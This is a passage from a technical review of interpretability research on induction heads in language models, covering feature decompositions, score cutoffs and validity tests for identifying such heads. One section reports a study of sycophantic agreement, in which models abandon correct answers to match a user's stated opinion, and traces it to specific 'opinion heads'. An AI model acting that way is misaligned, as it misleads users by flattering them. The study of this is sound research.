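Polysemantic heads complicate the evidence from ablation, because removing a head removes all its functions at once. If a head with a high prefix-matching score also does something else, the drop in performance on real text may come from losing that other function.

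A polysemantic head can still keep its functions separate. A neuron writes along a single direction, so later layers need input from other neurons to distinguish its meanings. But a head writes in many directions, so it can put information about years in one and information about line width in another. Such a head would be a bundle of separate mechanisms that share the same matrices, and one of them could be an induction mechanism.

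### Features as a smaller unit

Many researchers now try to divide a model's activity into features, which are directions that each stand for something recognisable, such as "this text is about pets". The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rewrite a vector as the sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, applied it to attention layers. They joined the outputs of all the heads in a layer, before W_O acts on them, into one vector z and wrote it as

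z = Σᵢ fᵢ dᵢ + b + ε

where dᵢ is the direction for feature i, fᵢ is how active the feature is (usually zero), b is a constant and ε is whatever the dictionary fails to capture. Each head has its own section of z, so each dᵢ also has a section dᵢₖ for every head k. The head's share of the feature is

hᵢₖ = ‖dᵢₖ‖ / Σⱼ ‖dᵢⱼ‖

with the sum running over all heads in the layer. A feature can therefore belong mostly to one head or be divided among several.

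In a two-layer model, one feature activates when a token that came before "board" appears again. After "blackboard", for example, it activates at the next "black" and makes "board" more likely. Its strong activations almost always fit this description. In a million tokens, Kissane and colleagues found 68 cases that fitted the pattern without activating the feature. They checked all 68 by hand and judged that "board" was not a sensible prediction in any of them. They also found hundreds of similar features, each for a different predicted token.

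They also used features to estimate how many of GPT-2 small's heads are polysemantic. For each head, they inspected the ten features in which it had the largest share. All ten were closely related in only 14 of the 144 heads, so they estimated that about 90 per cent of the heads do at least two different things. They checked one case without the autoencoder. Head 2 in layer 10 appeared to copy digits, as in "Image 2/8 … Image 5/8", and also to predict the random-looking characters at the end of some web addresses. Ablating it increased the loss on each task more than ablating any other head in the layer did.

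The figure of 90 per cent depends on human judgement about which features are related. It also doesn't measure how much each feature contributes to a head's output, because Kissane and colleagues ranked features by the head's share of each feature. A head could count as polysemantic because of two or three rarely active features, even if nearly all its output contributed to induction.

### Attention as a sum of feature pairs

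Sparse autoencoders trained on a layer's output describe what the heads write, but not why they attend where they do. HeadVis addresses this by rewriting the attention score itself. If the residual-stream vector at each position is approximately a sum of features, then the score that decides how much position i attends to position j becomes

score(i, j) ≈ Σₐ Σ_b fₐ(i) · f_b(j) · (dₐᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K d_b)

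With three active features at each position, the sum has nine terms, one for each pair. The part in brackets depends only on the head's weights and measures how strongly the head connects feature a in the query with feature b in the key. A similar sum for the OV circuit pairs the features at the attended position with the features the head writes. The largest terms in the two sums indicate why the head attended there and what it passed on.

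For an ordinary induction head, the largest term in the first sum should pair "the current token is X" with "the previous token was X". Luger and colleagues found a different pair when a head processed a poem. At the word "gleam", the head attended to the line break after "dream", although "gleam" had not appeared before. The query feature was an "ea" sound at the end of a line, and the key feature was a line break after an "ee" sound. The OV circuit worked as it does in a literal induction head, reading "the current token is a line break" and writing "say a line break".

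The poetry head matches by rhyme but copies literally. Luger and colleagues found other heads that match words across languages, match "aunt" with "uncle", or match the first item of one list with the first item of another. They interpret all of these as induction on features. Olsson and colleagues guessed that one rule covers both literal and abstract matching, and this interpretation makes their guess more precise: the computation stays the same, and only the features that have to match differ. It also suggests how the guess could be consistent with the separate effects of ablating token and concept heads, since two groups of heads can do the same computation on different features, and removing one group need not harm the other.

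The poetry head shows that describing heads by their features is useful, but it doesn't show that the attention head is the wrong unit, since Luger and colleagues explain the poetry head as a single head with one matching rule and one copying rule.

A head involved in answering multiple-choice questions was harder to interpret. None of the text that activated it most contained multiple-choice questions, and the plots that had separated the line-width head's behaviours showed one continuous cloud for this head. In the examples Luger and colleagues examined, the OV circuit always copied what was at the attended position, while the QK circuit matched "about to say something of this sort" with "this is the relevant content". But the features involved differed each time. Those for a multiple-choice question were never active at the same time as those for judging sentiment or following a dialogue.

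To find out whether the head processes these cases in the same way, Luger and colleagues passed the feature for "correct answer" through the head's key weights and looked for other features that ended up close to it. They found other features for relevant content, even though these pointed in almost unrelated directions before the head's weights acted on them. In the line-width head, the same procedure for a year feature found only other year features. Luger and colleagues' best guess is that the answer-selection head has one general behaviour, but they say they are not fully convinced. They examined only a handful of examples and don't have a description precise enough to test against the rest. Craver's problem about mechanisms applies here too, since whether the head has one function or many depends partly on how general a description a researcher will accept.

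Features can also explain attention that makes no sense when we look only at tokens. In a passage about a trip to Zambia, another head attended from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a" in a remark about having a real laugh. An earlier head had written information about Zambia at that "a". Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" reduced the attention from 0.87 to 0.08, since the later head tends not to pair a country with itself. The later head got the information about Zambia by K-composition, as an induction head does.

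### One computation spread over several heads

If heads are the wrong unit, some computations should also be divided among several heads. Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic looked for evidence of this in *Progress on Attention* (2025). They ask readers to treat their results like preliminary findings that a colleague might share at a lab meeting.

They began by training a new attention layer to imitate an existing one. The new layer had many more heads, and a penalty kept each of them simple. The penalty was roughly

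(size of W_QK × size of W_OV)^β, with β between ½ and 1

where "size" is the nuclear norm, which tends to be smaller for matrices that use few directions. In theory, this should split a head that stores several unrelated associations into separate heads, but keep an induction mechanism whole. Matching and copying would stay in one head, with as many directions as each needs. Some of the new heads did appear to perform induction. But the results were messy, and Jermyn and colleagues could not solve the problems with training, so they moved to simpler experiments.

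The most successful of these used a multitoken transcoder. It reads features at each position, moves them to later positions and decodes them there. Each feature has its own weighted mixture of the layer's existing attention patterns:

A_feature = Σₕ wₕ Aʰ

A feature depends on a single head if its weight for that head is large and its weights for the other heads are near zero. Jermyn and colleagues trained transcoders on an 18-layer model, with 100,000 features that could each use several heads, then compared them with versions in which each feature could use only one. The restricted versions usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same accuracy, and their features were harder to interpret. In a separate experiment, an autoencoder trained on two layers together needed about half as many active features as two autoencoders trained separately.

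Jermyn and colleagues saw the first comparison as moderate evidence that features are spread across heads, and the second as significant evidence that they are spread across layers. But a model with fewer restrictions usually fits better, so some advantage is expected. A year later, Luger and colleagues, some of whom had worked on the 2025 update, still suspected that some features are spread across heads, but they knew of no confirmed example in a real large language model.

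The results for induction are more favourable to heads. Jermyn and colleagues found many induction features, and the mixtures of heads behind them relied mainly on heads already known to be induction heads. In another experiment, they tried to reconstruct attention patterns from matched pairs of query and key features. About a thousand induction features, including some for surnames and for syllables beginning with C or K, accounted for nearly all of the reconstruction. They found this puzzling and thought it might be a fault of the method, since adding more features did not improve the reconstruction.

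### Dividing the weights instead

Features describe a model's activity on particular inputs, whereas the mechanism that produces this activity is in the weights. Parameter decomposition divides the weights directly. It writes each matrix as a sum of very simple pieces,

W = Σ_c u_c v_cᵀ

where each piece reads along one direction, v_c, and writes along another, u_c. Training looks for pieces that add up to the original matrix, with as few of them as possible needed on any one input. In a typical implementation, one large matrix holds the query weights of every head in a layer, so a piece can run through several heads.

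Christensen and Smith (2025), in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, tried this on a two-layer model with one head per layer. Each input was a sequence of random tokens with a special token somewhere in the middle and again at the end. The model had to predict the token that followed the first appearance. The method recovered the expected pair, a previous-token head in the first layer and an induction head in the second.

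The second head needed one query piece and one key piece, but eleven value pieces, of which about five were active at a time. Christensen and Smith think it needed more value pieces because it has to convey which of 128 tokens it found, and a single direction can't carry that much information. Matching was unusually easy because only the special token had to match. The method found induction without being given a description of it, but the experiment couldn't test whether induction spreads over several heads, because each layer had only one.

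Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, applied a related method to all 72 of GPT-2 small's main weight matrices, linking each piece of a matrix to a feature that is active when the model uses that piece. In head 5 of layer 5, a known induction head, they found a query piece that is active on names and a key piece that is active on tokens following names. Removing both from the weights suppressed the head's induction pattern. The key piece carries information about the preceding token, but only that it was a name, not which name, so it cannot account for how the head picks the right one. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that some mechanisms may need a finer decomposition.

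*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) makes the strongest claim about computations that cross heads. It decomposes a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters and reports attention pieces that span several heads and interact in interpretable ways. The method counts pieces as unnecessary on an input only if removing any combination of them, in whole or in part, preserves the model's output, and it searches for the combinations whose removal changes the output most. Two pieces that cancel out therefore count as necessary, because removing either one alone changes the output even though removing both does not.

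They published this the day after Luger and colleagues wrote that nobody had confirmed a feature spread across heads in a real large language model. Whether it fills that gap depends partly on whether such a small model counts. The method may also work less well on larger models. Cao and colleagues tested it on one weight matrix from each of two models, with 2 billion and 8 billion parameters. A language model was given five texts and had to pick the one that did not activate the same piece as the other four. It was right 20 and 22 per cent of the time, while guessing would give 20 per cent. With Cao and colleagues' own method, it was right 62 and 57 per cent of the time. Independent results would be useful, because Cao and colleagues were testing a rival method.

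### Whether there is a right way to divide a network

Sharkey and colleagues describe the goal as carving a network "at its joints", a phrase philosophers have long used for natural kinds. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) questions whether there is a single correct way to divide a network. Biologists explain an animal's behaviour by its organs, its cells or the molecules inside them, depending on what they want to know. Each level contains mechanisms, and the lowest isn't more real than the others.

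Their main example is feature splitting. When researchers train a larger dictionary, one feature often divides into several more specific ones, and they have no principled way to decide which version is correct. This is a serious problem for someone looking for the true features, but it may not be one for Williams and colleagues, because a coarse dictionary and a fine one can serve different purposes. They recommend judging a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention. Bushnaq and colleagues hope to find a network's "ground truth" mechanisms, but they note that this requires accepting that such mechanisms exist outside toy models.

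If this pluralism is right, nobody can show that the head is the wrong unit for every purpose, though it could still be a poor unit for particular inferences. We need to know about a head to predict the effect of removing it, but knowing which features can match, wherever in the model the matching happens, may be more useful for predicting whether the model will recognise a rhyme. A realist like Khalidi can accept this, since choosing what to study doesn't change the causal structure.

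### What heads have in their favour

Defenders of heads can reply that the boundaries of a head are part of the model. Each head forms its own attention pattern, and its OV circuit can read only from the positions that pattern attends to. This is why matching and copying strengthen each other during training, as Singh and colleagues found. Learning to copy in one head does not help if the matching happens in another. So even if engineers chose the number of heads arbitrarily, the boundaries between heads constrained training.

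Researchers can also remove a head exactly, whereas they can only approximate features, sometimes poorly. Sharkey and colleagues report that when researchers replaced some of GPT-4's internal activity with a reconstruction from 16 million features, its loss rose to that of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. The features found also depend on the size of the dictionary and how few features should be active at once, both of which researchers choose, and on the text used to train the autoencoder. Autoencoders trained on general text tend to lack good features for a model's refusal of harmful requests, while those trained on conversations have them. Parameter decomposition faces a similar difficulty, because a weight matrix can be written as a sum of simpler pieces in many ways. Cao and colleagues use features to narrow the choice, so their pieces depend partly on the choices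 made in finding the features.

This particularly affects induction. Luger and colleagues note that each feature can write in only one direction under several methods, including attention-output autoencoders, multitoken transcoders and the method of *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (2025). Copying needs many directions, so these methods split it into many features, such as "board" and the hundreds like it, though it might be better understood as a single behaviour. Someone who replaces heads with these features to avoid an artificial grouping may therefore split one behaviour artificially. Luger and colleagues expect better units to look roughly like attention heads, some of them with many dimensions.

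Sparse autoencoders have also led researchers back to individual heads. Kissane and colleagues noticed that the autoencoder features of GPT-2 small's two induction heads in layer 5 were different. Head 1's features mostly involved matches of two or more tokens, while head 5's mostly needed only one. They confirmed this difference without the autoencoder, using repeated random tokens. When the matching stretch grew from one token to two or more, head 1's induction score rose from below 0.3 to above 0.7, whereas head 5 already scored about 0.7 with one. The difference between the heads also held in real text. When the researchers changed a token in longer matches so that only one token still matched, head 1's average score fell from 0.55 to 0.05, but head 5's was still 0.43.

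The weakest part of the defence is the claim that many heads have one dominant behaviour. The 14 candidates in GPT-2 small are too few to support it, although the count doesn't measure dominance. Splitting a polysemantic head into simpler heads, as Luger and colleagues propose, would be a better test. A researcher could try to divide a high-scoring induction head into one part that performs induction and another that does everything else, then compare how much each contributes on ordinary text. Naming the whole head after induction would be reasonable if the induction part made nearly all of the contribution, but misleading if it made only a tenth, even though the induction itself was real.

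## Whether the scores mark a boundary and agree

Researchers have to decide from the scores which heads are induction heads before they can ask how an induction head works or whether to split it into parts. If there were a clear gap between high and low scores, they could say they had found a boundary, but if the scores run smoothly from low to high, someone has to choose where the category ends. If the category is real, different kinds of measurement should also pick out the same heads.

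### A continuum with a clear upper end

Olsson and colleagues call their measurements "a continuum", but add that a clear subset of heads does much better than chance. Their remark supports the claim that some heads are unusual, but not that a gap separates them from the rest. Human height is also a continuum, yet professional basketball players are far taller than a random group of people.

In an appendix, Olsson and colleagues add that the distribution of scores is sharper in their small models than in the full-scale ones. So the division between high-scoring and low-scoring heads is probably least clear in large models, where the wiring is also hardest to trace. Readers cannot tell from their plots whether the scores have two peaks. For models with more than 100 heads, they plot a sample that favours heads with high prefix-matching scores, which makes these heads look more common than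 they are.

The same appendix contains better evidence that induction heads are a natural kind. Heads that match prefixes are more likely to copy as well, and the correlation is stronger among the heads with the highest prefix-matching scores. Oversampling heads that match prefixes well doesn't explain this, because it doesn't change how often such heads copy. A cluster theorist would expect this pattern from a kind with vague boundaries, whose properties go together reliably in clear examples and less reliably in borderline ones.

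Two peaks would not prove that there are two kinds of head either, because of how a head calculates attention. Suppose a head has 76 positions to choose from. Its QK circuit gives the correct position an advantage of d over the other 75, which all score the same. The share of attention that goes to the correct position is then

e^d / (e^d + 75)

| Advantage d | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
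| Share of attention | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.42 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

If a model's heads had advantages spread evenly between 0 and 8, about two-thirds of them would score below 0.2 or above 0.8. A plot of their scores would show two groups, even though the underlying advantages varied smoothly.

A head's score can also move from one end of the scale towards the other when the test changes. Kissane and colleagues tested head 1 in layer 5 of GPT-2 small, which would pass a cutoff of 0.5 when two or more tokens match but not when only one does.

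### Where researchers put the cutoff

Many studies rank heads by prefix matching and take the top of the list. Doan, Hiraoka and Inui (2025), in *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning*, took the top 3 per cent, or 31 of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B. They then removed heads from the top of the list while the model tried to recognise patterns such as "XHXH" from examples. Removing one head made little difference, but removing three or more reduced the share of patterns it recognised by about 75 per cent. The model's output was also breaking down, and the same experiment on Qwen2.5-7B gave smoother results, so the drop is only weak evidence that three heads are mainly responsible and the other 28 are on the list only because of the cutoff.

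*In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* (Pouw, Mohebbi and colleagues, 2026) uses prefix matching as a "behavioral proxy" for induction heads in SpiritLM, a version of Llama-2-7B trained further on a mixture of speech and text. The researchers listed the 50 heads that scored highest on speech tokens, which each cover 25 milliseconds of sound, and the 50 that scored highest on text tokens. The lists shared 25 heads. Two unrelated lists of 50 from 1,024 heads would share two or three, so the overlap shows that many heads match prefixes in both speech and text. The researchers suggest that the remaining heads specialise in one or the other. However, a head that ranks 10th for speech and 51st for text would count as a speech specialist, though it scores nearly as high on text as some heads on both lists.

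A fixed number of heads is also a larger share of some models than of others. Fedorchenko and Alumäe (2026), in *Induction Head Origins of SLAM-ASR Speech Recognition Models*, studied three language models that transcribe speech. They took the ten heads with the highest prefix-matching scores in each model and stopped them from attending to the speech. The share of words transcribed wrongly rose from about 4 per cent to between 23 and 54 per cent in Gemma 2-2B, but only to between 7 and 8 per cent in Llama 3.2-3B and between 4 and 6 per cent in Ministral 3-3B. Ten heads are about 5 per cent of the heads in Gemma and less than 2 per cent in the others, so the results don't show whether Gemma relies more on its induction heads or lost a larger share of them.

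Bajaj and colleagues avoid choosing a number by removing more and more heads, starting with the highest-scoring. For comparison, they remove random heads from those ranked below the top 300. This is a sensible way to test whether the top of the ranking matters, but it doesn't separately examine the middle, where a boundary would have to be.

A fixed threshold is another possibility. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Chen, Luo and Pan, 2026) followed one induction head in each of four small Pythia models and dated its formation by its prefix-matching score, which typically rose from a noise level of about 0.1 to between 0.4 and 0.5. The paper used these values to choose which part of training to study, not to count heads. They would not transfer well to studies with longer sequences, because the paper's test repeats only 8 to 20 tokens, and at that length evenly spread attention would already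 score about 0.05 on average. A threshold of 0.4 would also have excluded the head in the 70-million-parameter model, which had reached only 0.30 by the end of the period examined, when the heads in the other three models had reached 0.43 to 0.51.

The choice of cutoff can affect substantive findings. *Through the Bottleneck* (2026) classifies five of a model's 192 heads as induction heads, all in layer 12, but a slightly lower cutoff might have added heads from other layers. The study also scores heads on short children's stories, which, unlike random tokens, do not rule out ordinary copying heads. Each layer of the model computes its keys and values from a shared compressed vector, and the paper suggests that this makes it efficient for induction heads to form in one layer. If the clustering is real, it is the sort of discovery a natural kind should support. The location of induction heads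 varies in other designs. Olsson and colleagues found them in the last layer of small attention-only models, but mostly in the first half of models with 24 or 40 layers.

The table compares the rules. Unless it states otherwise, the score is for prefix matching.

| Study | Text used for the test | Rule | Heads selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yin and Steinhardt | Repeated random tokens | Top 2 per cent | About 20 of 1,024 |
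| Doan and colleagues | 50 random tokens, four times | Top 3 per cent | 31 of 1,024 |
| Pouw and colleagues | Prompts of speech and text | Top 50 for each | 50 of 1,024 for each |
| Fedorchenko and Alumäe | 50 random tokens, twice | Top 10 or top 3 per cent | 10, or 6 to 25 |
| Bajaj and colleagues | 1,000 common tokens, twice | Remove heads from the top down | An increasing number |
| Chen and colleagues | 8 to 20 random tokens, twice | Rise from about 0.1 to 0.4–0.5 | One in each model |
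| *Through the Bottleneck* | 64-token passages from stories | Attention to tokens after a match | 5 of 192 |
| *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* | 50 random tokens, twice | Above the 95th percentile for prefix matching and copying | 7 and 15 of 1,024; 5 of 672 |

Only the last study in the table requires a high copying score. A researcher could instead multiply a head's two scores into a single number, but the result would depend on an arbitrary choice of scale. In the 2022 paper, the literal-copying head scored 0.75 for prefix matching and 0.89 for copying, and the pattern-matching head scored 0.94 and 0.69. Their products are 0.67 and 0.65, so the literal-copying head ranks first. However, the copying score runs from −1 to 1. If we convert it to a scale from 0 to 1, as for prefix matching, the products become 0.71 and 0.79, and the pattern-matching head ranks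 first.

### What the 95th percentile shows

A percentile cutoff fixes in advance how many heads qualify, though it sounds more objective than a round number such as 0.4. In a model with 1,024 heads, about 51 will score above the 95th percentile for prefix matching whatever the heads do, even if the model has never been trained.

The count becomes informative when a head has to pass on both scores. If prefix matching and copying were unrelated, the expected number of heads above both cutoffs would be

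1,024 × 0.05 × 0.05 ≈ 2.6

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct each have 1,024 heads, so if prefix matching and copying scores ranked the heads identically, 51 heads in each model would be in the top 5 per cent on both. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* reports 7 in Llama and 15 in Mistral. In Gemma-2-9B-it, 5 of the 672 heads pass, compared with 1.7 expected by chance. Across the three models, heads reach the top 5 per cent on both scores about three to six times as often as they would by chance. Yet in Llama, about 44 of the 51 best heads for prefix matching are not among the 51 best for copying.

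One might expect more overlap than this, because the study's copying score partly measures matching too. Olsson and colleagues kept matching out of their copying test by using tokens that do not repeat. The later study tests copying on repeated tokens, and a head scores well if it raises the logit of the token that comes next. A head that attends to the wrong place will usually fail this test even if its OV circuit copies perfectly.

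The top 5 per cent may be too loose a cutoff. Crosbie and Shutova found only about 30 heads with a prefix-matching score of 0.3 or more in Llama-3-8B, a closely related model, so some of the 51 probably match prefixes weakly. A head also gets a low copying score if later layers finish the copying. Matching and copying may therefore still go together in the clearest induction heads, but the small overlap shows that selecting heads by prefix matching alone will include many that would fail a stricter test.

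### Whether different measures pick the same heads

Psychologists judge a test by two standards that are useful here. A questionnaire about depression has convergent validity if its results agree with those of other methods, such as an interview with a psychiatrist. It has discriminant validity if people who are anxious but not depressed don't score high on it. Agreement is more convincing when the methods have little in common, because two similar questionnaires may share the same faults.

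Different measures of induction heads agree best in small models. Olsson and colleagues found that a measure based on weights correlated well with prefix matching in their attention-only models. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) examines a two-layer attention-only model in which previous work had used scores to identify two induction heads, and it also classifies them as induction heads based on the tokens they handle in real text. This agreement is partly built in, because prefix matching measures attention to the right place, and the paper's method counts a token as part of an induction pattern only if the head attends most strongly to that place. The study also found that, despite sharing a label, the two heads specialise in different data, and one developed several thousand training steps after the other.

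A comparison based entirely on weights is more demanding, because the prefix-matching score depends entirely on behaviour. Bento (2026), in *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone*, provides one for models with rotary position encoding. These models rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on their position, so the distance between two tokens can affect how much attention one gives the other. Bento measures how strongly it can do so in each head. Let G = W_Qᵀ W_K be the matrix that compares two tokens when distance has no effect, and let

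P(Δ) = W_Qᵀ (R(Δ) − I) W_K

be the change that a distance of Δ makes, where R(Δ) is the rotation and I is the identity matrix. The measure is

ρ = average of ‖P(Δ)‖² / ‖G‖²

over distances of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, up to the longest text the model can read. If ρ is zero, distance cannot affect the head's attention scores at any of these distances. An induction head ought to have a low ρ, because it should find a matching token wherever that token happens to be.

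In four models with between 135 million and 7 billion parameters, the rank correlation between ρ and the induction score was between −0.55 and −0.74, so heads with a low ρ tend to have high induction scores. The ten heads with the highest induction scores all fell in the lowest 7 to 30 per cent for ρ, depending on the model. The result was weakest for Mistral-7B, where ten heads chosen at random would all fall in the lowest 30 per cent only about six times in a million.

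Bento concludes that a low ρ is necessary but not sufficient for induction. It is clearly not sufficient, since about 300 heads in Mistral-7B fall in the lowest 30 per cent. The evidence doesn't establish that it is necessary, because it shows a strong tendency in only four models and allows for exceptions below the top ten. The measure also covers only the QK circuit, so it can't show whether a head copies.

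Researchers disagree about whether copying adds anything to prefix matching. Doan and colleagues argue that copying is too widespread to single out induction heads. They cite Bansal and colleagues, who removed heads in ascending order of copying score and tracked the model's total capacity for copying. The total fell almost in a straight line from the first heads removed. If only a few heads copied, removing the others would have made little difference, and the total would have dropped steeply at the end.

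This is a good argument against using the copying score alone, but it doesn't show that prefix matching is enough. Although many other heads also copy, a copying test can still rule out heads that don't, such as the few in the 2022 paper that match prefixes well but have negative copying scores.

Chen and colleagues also found that information about copying is useful when they looked for the training data responsible for a head. For each sample of training text z, they estimated its influence on a measure f of how well the head works:

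influence(z) = −∇fᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here ∇L(z) describes how changes to the head's weights would affect the loss on the sample, and ∇f describes how they would affect the measure. The matrix H⁻¹ adjusts for the loss being more sensitive to some changes than to others. In the main version, f is the head's direct contribution to the logit of the token it should copy, so a high f requires the head both to attend to the right place and to copy from it. A version that measured only prefix matching did worse at finding the influential data.

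Chen and colleagues checked the main version by retraining the models. Leaving out the most influential samples, at most 10 per cent of the total, delayed or weakened the induction heads, and repeating them made the heads form sooner. Leaving out or repeating random samples had little effect. They measured the results by prefix matching, so the samples that most helped a head copy also helped it match. This supports convergent validity, although the models had no more than 160 million parameters.

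The speech studies test whether prefix matching predicts anything in a very different setting, speech transcription. Fedorchenko and Alumäe used language models trained only on text, and trained a small network to convert a speech encoder's output into vectors these models could read. The language model then writes the transcript word by word. A head that finds the current word in the speech and attends to what comes next would be doing something close to induction, with the spoken word as the first occurrence and the transcribed word as the second.

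They compared the 3 per cent of heads with the highest prefix-matching scores with the 3 per cent whose removal did the most damage to transcription. The two groups shared 33 to 40 per cent of their heads, compared with 4 to 9 per cent for random heads from the same layers. For 64 to 76 per cent of tokens, the part of the speech that the prefix-matching heads attended to most was the word the model was about to write. So a score from random text tokens gives information about how a model handles speech, but it misses most of the heads whose removal does the most damage to transcription.

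Pouw and colleagues tested the opposite task, in which SpiritLM reads a sentence aloud after seeing an example. Removing the 50 heads with the highest prefix-matching scores for either speech or text made the model much worse, while removing 50 random heads made it only slightly worse. They also found that heads' scores were distributed similarly on random tokens and on the prompts. Similar distributions don't establish that the same heads score highly on both, since two tests can produce them while ranking individual heads differently.

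Neither speech study measured copying. Fedorchenko and Alumäe define an induction head as one that matches and copies, and explain how it gets its information from a previous-token head, but they choose heads by prefix matching alone. Their results are good evidence that prefix-matching heads help transcribe speech. Calling these heads induction heads assumes that they also meet the rest of the definition.

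### Telling induction heads from other heads

*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* examines why a model gives up a correct answer when the user suggests a wrong one. In the main experiment, the user writes "I believe the answer is (B)" and the model's reply begins "I believe the answer is (". An ordinary induction head would match the bracket, attend to the earlier "B" and copy it. The model would then seem to agree with the user when it was only continuing a repeated phrase. This possibility was a practical reason to test discriminant validity.

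To find the heads responsible, the researchers ran each question with and without the user's opinion. They then copied a head's output from the run without the opinion into the same point in the run that included the opinion. In Llama, doing this for four heads cut the share of questions on which the model agreed with the user from 100 to 13.5 per cent. These "opinion heads" act several layers before the model retrieves an answer.

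The top ten opinion heads in Llama failed the test for induction heads because all ten had copying scores near zero. Of the top 20 opinion heads in each of the other two models, five in Mistral and three in Gemma were above the 95th percentile for prefix matching, where one in each would be expected by chance, but none were above it for copying. A study that used only prefix matching would have called a quarter of the 20 Mistral heads induction heads. This is the best evidence against dropping the copying score, because doing so here would change the explanation of what a model is doing.

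However, a low copying score doesn't prove that the opinion heads carry no answer. These heads act before the answer is in a form that affects the logits directly, so a head that passed on "B" for a later layer to copy could score close to zero. The study includes two further experiments that make this less likely:

- The user describes the wrong answer without using any of its words, for example by calling hydrogen the lightest and most abundant element. Eight of the top ten opinion heads in Llama are the same as before, although they no longer have a token to copy.
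- The researchers insert a head's output into an unrelated question. If the head carried the wrong answer itself, that answer should become more likely there too. The opinion heads have only about a fifth of the effect of the later heads that retrieve answers.

According to the study, opinion heads mostly carry a reference to the user's preferred answer, and later heads use that reference to find the answer itself. This distinguishes them from induction heads as defined in 2022. It would be harder to distinguish them from semantic induction heads, which also don't have to match a token or promote the one they attend to. A discriminant test can exclude less when the definition is looser.

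Chen and colleagues used training data to compare the three strongest induction heads in the smallest Pythia model, which has 24 heads, with three other heads. The samples that most influenced one induction head largely overlapped with those that most influenced the other two, but much less with those that most influenced the three comparison heads. Samples chosen for their effect on one induction head also affected all the induction heads about ten times as much as the other heads. This suggests that heads with high induction scores share a cause in the training data, which the test itself doesn't measure. But comparing the top three heads with three others can't show where the boundary between the two groups lies.

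Bento's measure has weaker discriminant validity, because any head that attends to certain content regardless of distance should have a low ρ, whether or not it performs induction. The prefix-matching score has a similar problem with function-vector heads, which usually have induction scores well above average. A high score is therefore good evidence that a head differs from most heads in the model, but a researcher who wants to attribute an effect to induction still has to rule out these alternatives.

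## Whether the same behaviour comes from the same mechanism

Two heads can have the same prefix-matching and copying scores but find their target in different ways. The claim that induction heads are one kind because they share a mechanism therefore needs evidence about their wiring. That evidence is strongest for two-layer models, and even there the wiring is more complicated than the 2021 description.

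### Two ways to find the same token

In the sequence "cup red tin sky red fox cup red", with positions numbered from 1 to 8, the induction pattern predicts "red" when the model reaches the second "cup" at position 7.

In the 2021 mechanism, the previous-token head adds a record of "cup" at position 2. The induction head's key at position 2 then matches its query at position 7, so the head attends to position 2 and copies "red".

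Olsson and colleagues saw evidence of another method in GPT-2, which they call "pointer arithmetic". GPT-2 adds a positional embedding, a vector that identifies the position, to each token's vector before the first layer. Elhage and colleagues compare these embeddings to addresses, and a head can copy an address much as it copies information about a token. At position 7, the method works as follows:

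1. An earlier head attends to the first "cup", at position 1, and copies the address of position 1 to position 7.
2. The induction head reads this address into its query and shifts it forward by one, so the query now represents position 2.
3. The query matches the key at position 2, which contains that position's own address. The head attends there and copies "red".

The shift is easy to do if the positional embeddings behave like waves. For a wave that turns by an angle ω at each token, the embedding of position n is p(n) = (cos ωn, sin ωn), and rotating it by ω gives p(n + 1). If R is this rotation and the earlier copy is at position m, the score for attending to position j is

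p(j) · R p(m) = cos(ω(j − m − 1))

which is highest at j = m + 1. A single wave also gives high scores to nearby positions and repeats after a full turn, so the model needs several. With two waves, one turning by 30 degrees per token and the other by 90, position 2 scores 2 in this example and the next best positions score 0.87. GPT-2 learns its positional embeddings during training, so the formula applies only as far as the learned vectors resemble waves.

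| | 2021 mechanism | Pointer arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Where the earlier head attends | One position back | An earlier copy of the current token |
| What it passes on | The preceding token | The position of the copy |
| Where it writes this | Position 2 | Position 7 |
| What the induction head compares | Tokens | Positions |
| Type of composition | K-composition | Q-composition |

In both cases the head attends to position 2 and promotes "red", so the behavioural test doesn't distinguish the two methods. Experiments on the earlier heads could distinguish them. Removing the previous-token heads should disable an induction head that uses the 2021 mechanism but not one that uses pointer arithmetic, and removing the heads that attend to earlier copies of the current token should do the reverse.

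The two methods should also differ when a token has appeared several times. At position 8, the current token is "red", which also appeared at positions 2 and 5. In the 2021 mechanism, the keys at positions 3 and 6 both match in full. In pointer arithmetic, the earlier head has to divide its attention between positions 2 and 5, so it passes on a mixture of the two addresses, each at half strength. With the same two waves, positions 3 and 6 score 1 each, and their lead over the highest-scoring wrong position falls from 1.13 to 0.32. Unless the model compensates, a pointer-arithmetic head should become less precise as a token repeats more often. A test that shows a random sequence only twice would not reveal this, because each token has only one earlier copy.

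There is little evidence for pointer arithmetic. Olsson and colleagues describe it in one paragraph and do not report how many heads use it or how they detected it. GPT-2 also does not seem to rely on it alone. Cao and colleagues found that a known induction head in GPT-2 small has a key component that is active on tokens following names, which suggests that this head gets at least some of its information from shifted keys.

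Pointer arithmetic also depends on the architecture. The models that Olsson and colleagues trained use positional information only to compute queries and keys, so an earlier head has no positional information to copy. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotary position encoding, which many later models use, also keeps positions out of the residual stream. This rules out pointer arithmetic in those models, at least in the form seen in GPT-2, but it doesn't show that their induction heads use the 2021 mechanism.

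### Matching more than one token

At position 8, a head that matches only the current token cannot choose between "tin" and "fox", since both have followed "red". A head that also uses the preceding token can choose "tin", because "tin" followed "cup red" and "fox" followed "sky red".

Elhage and colleagues suggest how a head could do this. Its QK circuit would contain a second term,

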